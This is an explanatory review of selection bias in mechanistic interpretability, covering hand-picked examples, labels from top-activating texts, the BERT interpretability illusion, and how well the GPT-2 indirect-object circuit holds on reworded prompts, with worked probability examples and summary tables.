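# Selection bias in interpretability case studies, and how to report hand-picked findings

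## How a mechanistic finding is made and where selection enters

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's outputs by examining the computation inside it. Developers design a large language model's training procedure but don't write the algorithms the trained model runs, so researchers have to reverse-engineer them. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. Many of the field's best-known results are case studies, in which a researcher picks a prompt or a small family of prompts, traces what happens inside the model, and publishes the mechanism.

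Selection bias is an error in a conclusion that arises when researchers' choice of which cases to examine or show depends on the result. A mechanism can be real on the prompt in the figure but absent from most of the prompts a reader imagines it covers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, list cherry-picking among the field's evaluation problems, noting that papers often show carefully selected examples and may leave out the failures. Case studies also inform safety work on commercial models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present several from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and checked them with independent methods.

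### Parts and terms

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Almost all current models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has twelve. The model holds a long list of numbers at every token position, and each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. The numbers that a model computes on a given prompt are called its activations. They depend on context, so the word "bank" produces different activations in a sentence about rivers than in one about money.

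Each layer contains two main kinds of component, attention heads and neurons. Attention heads move information between positions, so a head can carry a name from the beginning of a sentence to the end. GPT-2 small has twelve heads per layer, 144 in all. Each neuron works at one position at a time and produces a single number. An easily interpreted neuron might produce a large value on the word "blue" and stay near zero everywhere else.

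Many neurons look less tidy than that. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show a neuron in a Llama model that is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the Gospel writer John. Observations like this led researchers to features. A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. On the token "dog", for example, a model might have active features for "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". To find features, researchers usually train a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary.

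Whether this detour is necessary is again an open question, though the selection problem is the same for neurons and learned features. The neuron above adds the same word, "John", in both contexts, and Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as learned features. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that researchers can study most neurons directly.

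A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers identify as responsible for a particular behaviour. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a text that mentions "Mr Dursley" and later breaks off after "Mr D". One attention head records, at each token, which token came before it. A later head uses that record to find the token that followed "D" the first time, "urs", and makes it more likely as the next token.

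Some circuits describe a whole task, with effects averaged over a dataset of prompts. Others describe a single prompt, usually as an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others and the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin", alongside a more direct shortcut. The graph describes a more readable approximation of the model, so it is a hypothesis about the model itself.

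To test such a hypothesis, researchers use an intervention, a change to the model's internal activations that shows whether a component causes an effect. Ablation switches a component off, for instance by setting its output to zero or to an average value. Patching copies an activation from one run into another. For example, researchers can take one component's activation on "The capital city of Italy is", insert it while the model processes the same sentence about France, and see whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. Steering turns a feature up or down. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California in their place, the model answered "Sacramento".

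Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's behaviour remains when only the circuit is left working. Suppose a model scores the right name 3.56 points above the wrong one on average, and the circuit alone keeps a margin of 2.67. Its faithfulness is 2.67/3.56, or 75%. The ratio can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports values above 1, where the circuit outscores the whole model, and values below 0. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, built pairs of circuits of equal size and showed that the score can be higher for the one that reproduces the model's behaviour less well.

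### One study, choice by choice

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went shopping, John handed a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The researchers traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads and named groups of them by role. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, some suppress attention to the repeated name, and "Name Mover Heads" copy the remaining name to the output. The researchers explained their choices unusually fully, so the paper shows well where choices enter even in careful work.

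Wang and colleagues chose the behaviour first, and write that the task "is linguistically meaningful and admits an interpretable algorithm". Rai and colleagues similarly advise picking a behaviour at which the model is highly accurate, since poor performance suggests that there may be no mechanism to find. The advice is sound for anyone who wants to finish a study, but it produces a literature made up largely of behaviours that someone expected to be explicable. Choosing prompts carefully afterwards cannot undo that selection.

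Wang and colleagues then generated sentences from 15 templates. A template is a fixed sentence pattern whose slots researchers fill with different words to make many prompts. They filled the slots with random names, places and objects, using only names that take up a single token. They measured the model's performance over 100,000 sentences, which contain a large sample of names and places but only 15 sentence patterns. The prompt population, meaning the defined set of inputs that a claim is meant to cover, is therefore whatever those 15 patterns can generate. A claim about "how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects" covers a much wider population.

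Many studies next drop the prompts that the model gets wrong. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17__", which the model should complete with a later year, "considering only prompts with valid model predictions". How many prompts this removes depends on the task and on what counts as right. In the study by Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, whereas *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model and task, presumably with different prompts or stricter scoring. At 79.7%, a filter would discard about one prompt in five. Filtering is reasonable if the question is how the model succeeds. But the same mechanism may also run on the discarded prompts, where it either produces the wrong answer or is outweighed by something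 else, and the filter hides both cases.

Researchers next choose among many analysis settings. Wang and colleagues found that setting components' outputs to zero gave noisy results, so they replaced each output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that zeroing tests a circuit that includes what makes the model output a name at all, while averaging tests only what determines which name it outputs. The same paper found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to small changes of this kind.

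The default settings of *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit analysis, illustrate the other choices researchers make: a metric, 256 prompts for finding the circuit and 256 for evaluating it, a limit on the circuit's size, and a random seed. The method for ranking connections also matters. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery*, circuits found with one popular fast method scored below 0.3 in 17 of 59 cases, even on the same kind of data used to find them.

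Two kinds of ablation, three metrics and four circuit sizes make 24 possible analyses of the same prompts. A researcher who tries several and reports the best-looking one has selected on the result, even if the prompts were a random sample. To guard against this, a researcher can test the result on held-out prompts, meaning prompts set aside before the analysis and used only for this test. Another safeguard is preregistration, a dated record of the hypotheses, data and analysis made before anyone sees the results. A researcher can also run a multiverse analysis, which tries every defensible combination of settings and reports the spread of results.

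Researchers also select what to show in a figure. A raw attribution graph is too large to read, so Lindsey and colleagues prune it and group related features by hand into "supernodes". They also choose which prompts to present, and they openly call their examples "existence proofs" and "undoubtedly a biased sample". When a paper displays an example, readers need to know how many prompts, features or graphs the researchers examined, including those that yielded nothing.

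The last choice is whether to publish. If twenty groups look for a mechanism and one finds it, the literature may contain one paper reporting one success, even if nobody did anything wrong. Barez and colleagues note that papers may also omit figures on coverage, which is how much of a set of prompts, of the computation on one prompt, or of the model's components an explanation accounts for. Readers can check whether a published paper reports its coverage, but they have no way to find out about the nineteen unpublished searches.

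### What a displayed example can support

Let p be the share of a prompt population on which a mechanism operates. An existence claim is that the mechanism operates on at least one specified input, so p is above zero. A prevalence claim gives a value or range for p. A universal claim is that p equals 1. One sound example is enough to establish the existence claim, and later failures on other prompts would not overturn it. One example cannot establish the universal claim, which a single counterexample would refute. How much the example tells us about prevalence depends almost entirely on how it was selected for reporting.

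The kinds of claim serve different purposes. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes investigations at Anthropic into real incidents, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An investigator needs a true statement about one event and doesn't need to estimate p. Someone using the same mechanism to monitor a deployed model needs to know how often it operates, because a monitor that relies on a mechanism present in 5% of cases will miss nearly all cases.

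Now suppose a researcher tries m prompts and shows one that worked. The mechanism fails to appear on any single prompt with probability 1 − p, so it fails on all m with probability (1 − p)^m. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

If a mechanism operates on one prompt in twenty (p = 0.05) and researchers try 50 prompts (m = 50), the chance that at least one prompt yields a figure for the paper is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. For a mechanism with p = 0.9, the chance is practically 100%. Seeing such a figure therefore favours the common mechanism over the rare one by a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.92, or about 1.08. A reader who began with even odds between the two should now put about 52% on the common one.

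If the researcher instead draws a single prompt at random and the mechanism appears, the ratio is 0.9/0.05 = 18. The same reader's confidence rises to about 95%, even though the prompt and the diagram could be identical in the two cases.

| Prompts tried | Chance of a success to show if p = 0.05 | Same chance if p = 0.9 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 90% | 18 |
| 5 | 23% | nearly 100% | 4.4 |
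| 10 | 40% | nearly 100% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 64% | nearly 100% | 1.6 |
| 50 | 92% | nearly 100% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 99% | nearly 100% | 1.01 |

Most of the drop happens early, with the first ten unreported attempts lowering the ratio from 18 to 2.5. A researcher can easily make that many attempts in an ordinary afternoon.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real searches break both assumptions. Fifty rewordings of one sentence tend to succeed or fail together, so they may amount to far fewer than fifty attempts, which makes a displayed success somewhat more informative than the table suggests. Researchers also try prompts on which they expect the mechanism to appear, so p is higher among the attempted prompts than in the population, and a success is informative only about prompts of that kind.

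Reporting the number of successes and the number of prompts tried fixes most of this problem. With 50 independent, randomly drawn prompts, 22 or more successes favour p = 0.9 over p = 0.05, and 21 or fewer favour p = 0.05. Most possible counts favour one value overwhelmingly, and the researcher can also use the count to calculate a confidence interval for p.

All this assumes that the example is sound. After a long enough search, even the existence claim can be false. The same formula applies, with p now the chance that a test comes out positive when there is nothing to find. At the conventional threshold of 5%, fifty such tests yield at least one false positive 92% of the time. Testing all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small for a correlation with some property of the text would produce about seven false positives on average from noise alone.

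*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, without correction for the number of comparisons, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model, with random weights, so the model had learned nothing. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, an uncorrected search still found internal activity that correlated with whether the review was positive.

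A stricter threshold removes that case. Other cases still pass because their effect is large compared with chance, even though it is no larger than in a random network. For those, the paper recommends running the whole analysis on a randomised network as a comparison.

Selection also affects findings tested by intervention. The same ablation on the same prompt gives the same result every time, but the explanation attached to that result is still the product of a search. A researcher chooses which components to group and what to call them, and *Dead Salmons* argues that several incompatible explanations can fit one behaviour equally well. A search that considers more candidates is more likely to find a spurious one that fits, so an explanation should be tested on something other than the data that suggested it. The Dallas example meets this standard fairly well. Lindsey and colleagues fixed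 their labels and groupings before they measured the interventions, and replacing Texas with California produced the one state capital that their account predicted.

### Why researchers pick examples anyway

Banning hand-picked examples would harm interpretability research. Olah and Jermyn argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that a young field does not yet know which hypotheses to test, and that a summary statistic helps only once the choice has narrowed to a few. They give an example from their own work on a way to extract features, where the summary statistics looked promising and they realized these were misleading only when they inspected the features. Random sampling would not have fixed this, because the measure itself was poor.

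Olah and Jermyn's best example is Robert Hooke's drawing of cells under a microscope. Even if Hooke looked at hundreds of dull specimens and mentioned none of them, the drawing would still show something real, because neither noise nor a flaw in the lens could produce structure that intricate. Some interpretability results may pass the same test. Olah and Jermyn caution that saliency maps, which are images meant to show which parts of a picture a network relied on, can look richly structured while mostly reproducing the structure of the original picture. They also concede that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative work.

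Researchers can also learn more from a clear case than from a typical one. The Dallas prompt has an intermediate step with a name, so the researchers could predict what should happen if they replaced it. On an average prompt, with many overlapping paths and no obvious intermediate step, it would be hard to make a prediction specific enough to be proved wrong.

None of this is evidence about prevalence. Hooke's drawing showed that cells exist but did not estimate how much living matter consists of them. Olah and Jermyn describe the same order of events, in which someone first has to see cells and the observation then develops over many decades into tools such as the white blood cell count.

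## Neurons and features described from their strongest examples

To find out what a neuron represents, researchers usually run a large collection of text through the model, rank the passages by how strongly they activate the neuron, and read the top ten or twenty. If those passages have something in common, they use it as the neuron's label. Researchers label learned features the same way, and they increasingly use another language model to read the passages.

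Describing a neuron from its strongest examples selects on the result by design. In a collection of 200,000 sentences, a label based on the top ten uses only one sentence in 20,000. The neuron may respond more weakly to quite different text, and these weaker responses can still affect the output. Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the highest activations account for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. The inputs that produced lower activations were often very different from the top examples and could not be reliably predicted from them. The ranking also depends on the collection, since a sentence about song lyrics can rank at the top only if the collection contains such sentences.

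### The same neuron on different datasets

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran into this dependence while looking for meaningful neurons in the language model BERT. Their pilot work on a single dataset had suggested clear meanings for many of them, including neuron 221 in the last layer. That neuron's top examples changed with the dataset, though the model stayed the same. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, those that activated it most asked what particular songs mean, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". On 58,645 passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences reported events and opened with a date, like one about a plan for a football stadium in June 2006. In sentences from online novels, the top examples had characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

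To see how common this was, they added a random sample of Wikipedia (203,736 items) and used 198,085 sentences from the novels, for 624,712 items in all. They pulled the top ten sentences for randomly selected neurons. For comparison, they also pulled the top ten for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all 768 numbers in BERT's last layer, and drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

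| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Mean number of sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

The samples are small, but the gap between the top-ranked sets and the random ones is too large to be chance, so the annotators were seeing real patterns in the sentences. However, each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets, while a neuron with a single meaning should show one. Random directions also did as well as neurons. There is no obvious reason BERT would use a random direction, so a clear pattern in the top ten is weak evidence that a neuron encodes that pattern.

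Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to geometry. The 768 numbers place each sentence at a point in a 768-dimensional space, where sentences on similar subjects lie close together. A neuron's top ten sentences are the ten points furthest out in one direction, so they are often close together and share a subject for that reason alone. Similarly, Italy's northernmost villages are mostly German-speaking, but "north" does not mean "German-speaking", and Britain's northernmost villages, in Shetland, are English-speaking. The datasets also occupy different regions of the space, and a simple classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its 768 numbers with high accuracy.

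The researchers tested the idea about neighbours by measuring how much the distances among a direction's top sentences overlapped with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 where annotators had seen a pattern and 0.010 where they had not. The difference is statistically clear, but both values are low, so I consider this part of the explanation plausible but not settled.

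Some of the top sentences were odd. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in the top ten for 56 neurons. Removing the most distant 10% did not eliminate the illusion. Differences between annotators also contributed, as one recorded 0.56 patterns per direction and another recorded 1.6.

The researchers also found some stable meanings when they looked beyond the top ten examples. They split each neuron's range into fifths and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. In any single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% did in all four, but almost none would by chance. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, cite the BERT result as one reason to scale back the whole field.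 The study itself supports the narrower conclusion that researchers should check a label on several datasets before believing it.

### A few circuits among many

Similar doubts apply to circuits. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that image networks consist of understandable features joined into circuits, and illustrated this with a few circuits from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. Critics objected that the examples came from a very large pool. InceptionV1 has thousands of neurons and far more connections, so anyone who searches it for a tidy arrangement will probably find one, and the essay did not account for the size of the search.

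The usual defence is that the work was exploratory. The essay labels its three main claims speculative and warns that it may be painting an "overly rosy picture". That is a fair defence of the circuits as existence claims, but a weaker defence of the statement that there is "usually a simple explanation" behind neurons that look mysterious at first. "Usually" makes this a claim about prevalence, and the support offered for it is the researchers' experience.

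One of the circuits later failed even as an existence claim. It showed a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. The researchers took this as a sign of superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons and separates them again later. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah in 2019, now writes that it was "the only one we showed, and the only one I ever saw". When the circuit was re-examined, no later neuron read the combination back out, and Cammarata knows of no published second example. By Cammarata's account, the circuit helped persuade much of the field to give up on neurons and train dictionaries of features instead. Readers in 2020 would have weighed it differently if they had known it was the only example.

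The best-known example of a tangled neuron, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, has had a similar history. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. This too interprets a single chosen neuron, and it needs the same testing as the interpretation it replaces.

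### Random samples and scored labels

In the following years, researchers began to report how often neurons could be interpreted at all. In 2022 Anthropic tested a change to the formula that computes a neuron's activation. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, the change raised from 35% to 60% the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis. These figures measure prevalence, although a quick, clear hypothesis can be wrong, as with neuron 221.

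Bills and colleagues at OpenAI went further in 2023 by scoring the labels. One language model wrote an explanation of a neuron from its top texts. A model then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations, on random texts as well as top ones. The random texts reveal labels that are too broad, such as "English prose", which fits every top passage but also fits prose that doesn't activate the neuron. Cammarata, who started the project, says about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

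Random texts are much less useful for checking moderate activations. If a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, a handful of random passages will almost never include one where it fires. To find out what moderate activations mean, a researcher has to sample them deliberately.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. According to Cammarata, the median neuron in the small model it studied scored 0 out of 14 on a rating scale, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis. Anthropic published features from a much larger model in 2024. The online catalogue includes 1,000 randomly selected features from each training run, as a reader noted in a comment on *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, a post about that release. Readers who doubt the famous examples can use it to see what an ordinary feature looks like.

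### Steering demonstrations

Steering can look like stronger evidence than a list of texts, because the researcher changes something inside the model and the output changes with it. But the reply shown may still be the strangest of many. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website about the open model Qwen3-8B, includes the reply "I am a smallpox virus," which the model gave when asked who it was with one neuron in layer 7 pushed up. The website also shows the size of the search, which pushed each of the model's 442,368 neurons up and then down, one at a time, and asked the same question.

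The site reports that the model said it was someone or something other than an AI in 34,220 of 884,736 replies, or 3.9%. A reader shown only the reply above might think that neurons commonly encode alternative identities. Even at a 3.9% rate, a hobbyist who pushed 50 randomly chosen neurons would have about an 86% chance of getting at least one such reply to post. The makers also say they retried incoherent replies with weaker pushes and kept the coherent reply from the strongest push. When they reran 580 clear personas under different computing conditions, 536 reappeared.

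All of this used a single question, and according to the site, a neuron may act differently on other prompts. Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that the effect of a single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activations, also varies widely from input to input. An average can hide this variation. If a vector raises a politeness score by 3 points on 70 prompts and lowers it by 2 points on another 30, the mean effect is still an increase of 1.5 points.

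Labels from top examples can still be good enough for picking useful neurons, even when the labels are incomplete. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons using their top-activating passages, automated descriptions and the words they promote in the output. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

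### The neuron studies of 2026

The figures from 2023 suggested that hardly any neurons could be understood. Cammarata now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a larger open model, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that represents one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two poles with one function each. Another 7% or so of poles have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

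Cammarata calls the audits behind these numbers preliminary and says the numbers depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In the sets examined most closely, about 97% of strong activations were not arbitrary mixtures, but those samples were relatively small.

The definition of a job is broad. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as ordinary growth from a single starting point, but a stricter judge might count two jobs. Annotators in the BERT study differed almost threefold in how many patterns they saw, and they saw patterns just as often in random directions. A figure of 90% would therefore be much more informative if several judges worked independently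 and the same procedure were also run on random directions.

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token to a few of many specialised blocks. Most neurons had one function or one that overwhelmingly dominated. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a better test than reading the top ten examples, but it would be harder to tell those passages from similar ones that don't activate the neuron.

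Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of activation or below the 3rd. This result and Oikarinen and Weng's may be about different ranges, which would explain why they seem to contradict each other. Out of 10,000 activations, 600 fall in those two tails, while the top ten make up only 0.1%. A label based on the top ten could miss most of what a neuron does even if one based on all 600 would describe it.

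The evidence that only strong activations matter much came from a single model. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in its expert blocks, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error and measured how many neurons had to be kept on each token in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The sparsity therefore extends to other models in a weaker form, and larger models have more active neurons to explain. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure.

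Shone and Dunlap changed what the label describes by looking at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. The automated description of what triggers the "John" neuron does not mention "John". Their figure of about 1% or less for two unrelated concepts at once is a share of occasions, whereas Cammarata's estimate is a share of neurons. A neuron could represent five unrelated concepts on five different occasions without adding to the 1% figure.

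Other researchers are divided over Cammarata's essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's internals. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises the issue of which prompts are chosen, and notes that the field set out to explain and predict what models do in unexpected situations.

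The BERT study does not refute the newer work, because the two measured different things. The BERT study's "neurons" were numbers in the last layer's output, which combine contributions from every earlier layer, while the 2026 studies examine individual units inside the layers. Those units may well keep their meanings better across datasets. Researchers could test this directly by labeling a random sample of them separately from Quora questions, encyclopedia articles and novels, and counting how many labels change.

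## A circuit for choosing a name in GPT-2, tested on reworded prompts

Indirect object identification is the task of finishing a sentence like "When Mary and John went shopping, John gave an apple to" with the right name, "Mary". Wang and colleagues found a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. It has become a standard test case, and several groups have since checked it on prompts that were not in the original study.

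Wang and colleagues argue that the circuit finds all the names so far (Mary, John, John), removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one left over. None of these steps depends on the wording around the names, so the circuit should work the same way in any sentence of this kind. The retests have mostly confirmed which attention heads are in the circuit, but they give good reason to doubt that the model follows the same procedure for every wording.

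### The original circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They took the signal that one attention head sends along one route, replaced it with the signal from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the model's preference for "Mary" fell. Three heads in the late layers directly and strongly raised the score of the right name. The researchers then looked for the heads that influence those three, and so on back towards the input. They identified 26 heads in seven groups.

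| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition by using the Previous Token heads' record |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
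| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Copy the name when the Name Movers are knocked out |

When the researchers set the other attention heads to average values, these 26 heads kept 87% of the model's average margin between the right name and the wrong one. The researchers did not replace the neurons' values, so the score only concerns attention heads.

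A circuit can score highly and still be missing parts. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Mover heads, the margin fell by only 5% because backup heads took over. They also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, which should affect both equally if the circuit is complete. The circuit passed this test when the heads were chosen at random or as whole groups. But a search for failures found a set whose removal left the two margins 3.09 points apart, compared with the model's original margin of 3.56. The score also depends on analysis settings. Researchers have since preregistered an analysis of 15,840 specifications on the same task.

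### Sentences that repeat both names

If both names occur twice, the second of the three steps removes both and leaves nothing to output. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% on the original prompts. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. The three-step account correctly implied this weakness. However, a model that followed only those steps would have had to guess, and GPT-2 small still gave the right name the higher probability about three times in four.

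In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the isolated circuit on prompts like these, using 200 of each kind.

| Prompts | Full model's margin | Original circuit's margin | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once, "John" twice | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Both names twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times, "John" twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

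The circuit did better than the full model on the sentences that its supposed algorithm cannot handle. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test a circuit, which is to cut every connection outside it. The original prompts repeat only "John", so the circuit includes connections that carry information about a repeated "John" but none that would do so for a repeated "Mary". In the full model, one S-Inhibition head splits its attention about equally between the two repeated names. In the isolated circuit, the same head receives information about only one repetition, so it mostly attends to "John" and suppresses the wrong answer. The circuit's high margin is a by-product of the test and doesn't explain how the model solves these sentences.

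Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits again, using the new prompts. Both new circuits used the same 26 heads as the original. Each additional "Mary" added ten connections to the original 110, so the original connections made up 92% and 85% of those in the new circuits. Faithfulness fell back to 0.77 and 0.78.

This is strong evidence that the heads generalise, at least to sentences built by extending the original ones. The three-step procedure generalised less well, because it doesn't account for the order of the names. When both names are repeated, the model has to choose which to suppress, and an early head seems to help by favouring whichever name came first. The model also did better when the correct name came first.

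### The same heads with different inputs

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of order more closely by tracing a separate circuit for every prompt. They balanced their prompts across 15 wordings and two name orders. The recipient comes first in the ABBA order ("Mary and John", then "John gave"), and the giver comes first in the BABA order ("John and Mary", then "John gave"). The researchers measured how much each pair of circuits differed and grouped the similar ones.

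GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into an ABBA group and a BABA group, and the wording made no clear difference within either. In Pythia-160M, another small open model, the circuits formed more groups, which corresponded to the wording. Someone who varied only the wording could therefore conclude that the circuit is stable in GPT-2 small and unstable in Pythia-160M, and would miss the main division in GPT-2 small.

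One Name Mover head in GPT-2 small appears in both groups but receives very different signals in each. In BABA prompts, the signals mark the recipient as the second item in a pair. In ABBA prompts the recipient comes first, so that cue is useless and the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed the researchers' test of interpretability. The descriptions are therefore suggestive at best, but the grouping doesn't depend on them.

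These results are compatible with those of Nainani and colleagues. The prompts use one circuit if circuits are defined by their heads, but at least two if they are defined by the signals that pass between heads. Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern when they translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese for a multilingual model. The languages shared components, but the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. A claim that two prompts use "the same circuit" is hard to evaluate unless researchers specify what has to match. The grouping covers only prompts that the models answered correctly.

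### 136 pairs of variants

In 2026, Rai, Geva and Yao ran a much broader test in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: seven for choosing a name, 17 for entity binding, five for addition and three for completing a repeated sequence. In entity binding, the model reads a list of which object is in which box and then has to give the contents of one box. Each variant changed the prompt's complexity, syntax or subject matter, for example by replacing "Mary" and "John" with "Person X" and "Person Y".

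The researchers used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested each model only on tasks it could do reasonably well. For every variant, they searched for a circuit on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of the model's connections, and tested the result on 200 held-out prompts. They measured faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

Here m is the average margin between right and wrong answers, G is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is a baseline in which activations from an altered prompt replace the originals. Suppose the margins are 4 for the full model, 3.4 for the circuit and 1 for the baseline. The circuit then scores (3.4 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.8. Without subtracting the baseline, it would score 3.4/4, or 0.85, but part of that score would come from a margin that remains even when no circuit is working.

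To test transfer, Rai, Geva and Yao ran a circuit from one variant on another variant's prompts, then compared its score with that of the second variant's own circuit. They counted a failure only if the shortfall was larger than random variation in the test prompts could explain, typically 5.6 percentage points. They compared only variants that differed in one respect, which gave 136 pairs across the three models.

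| Task | Transferred both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

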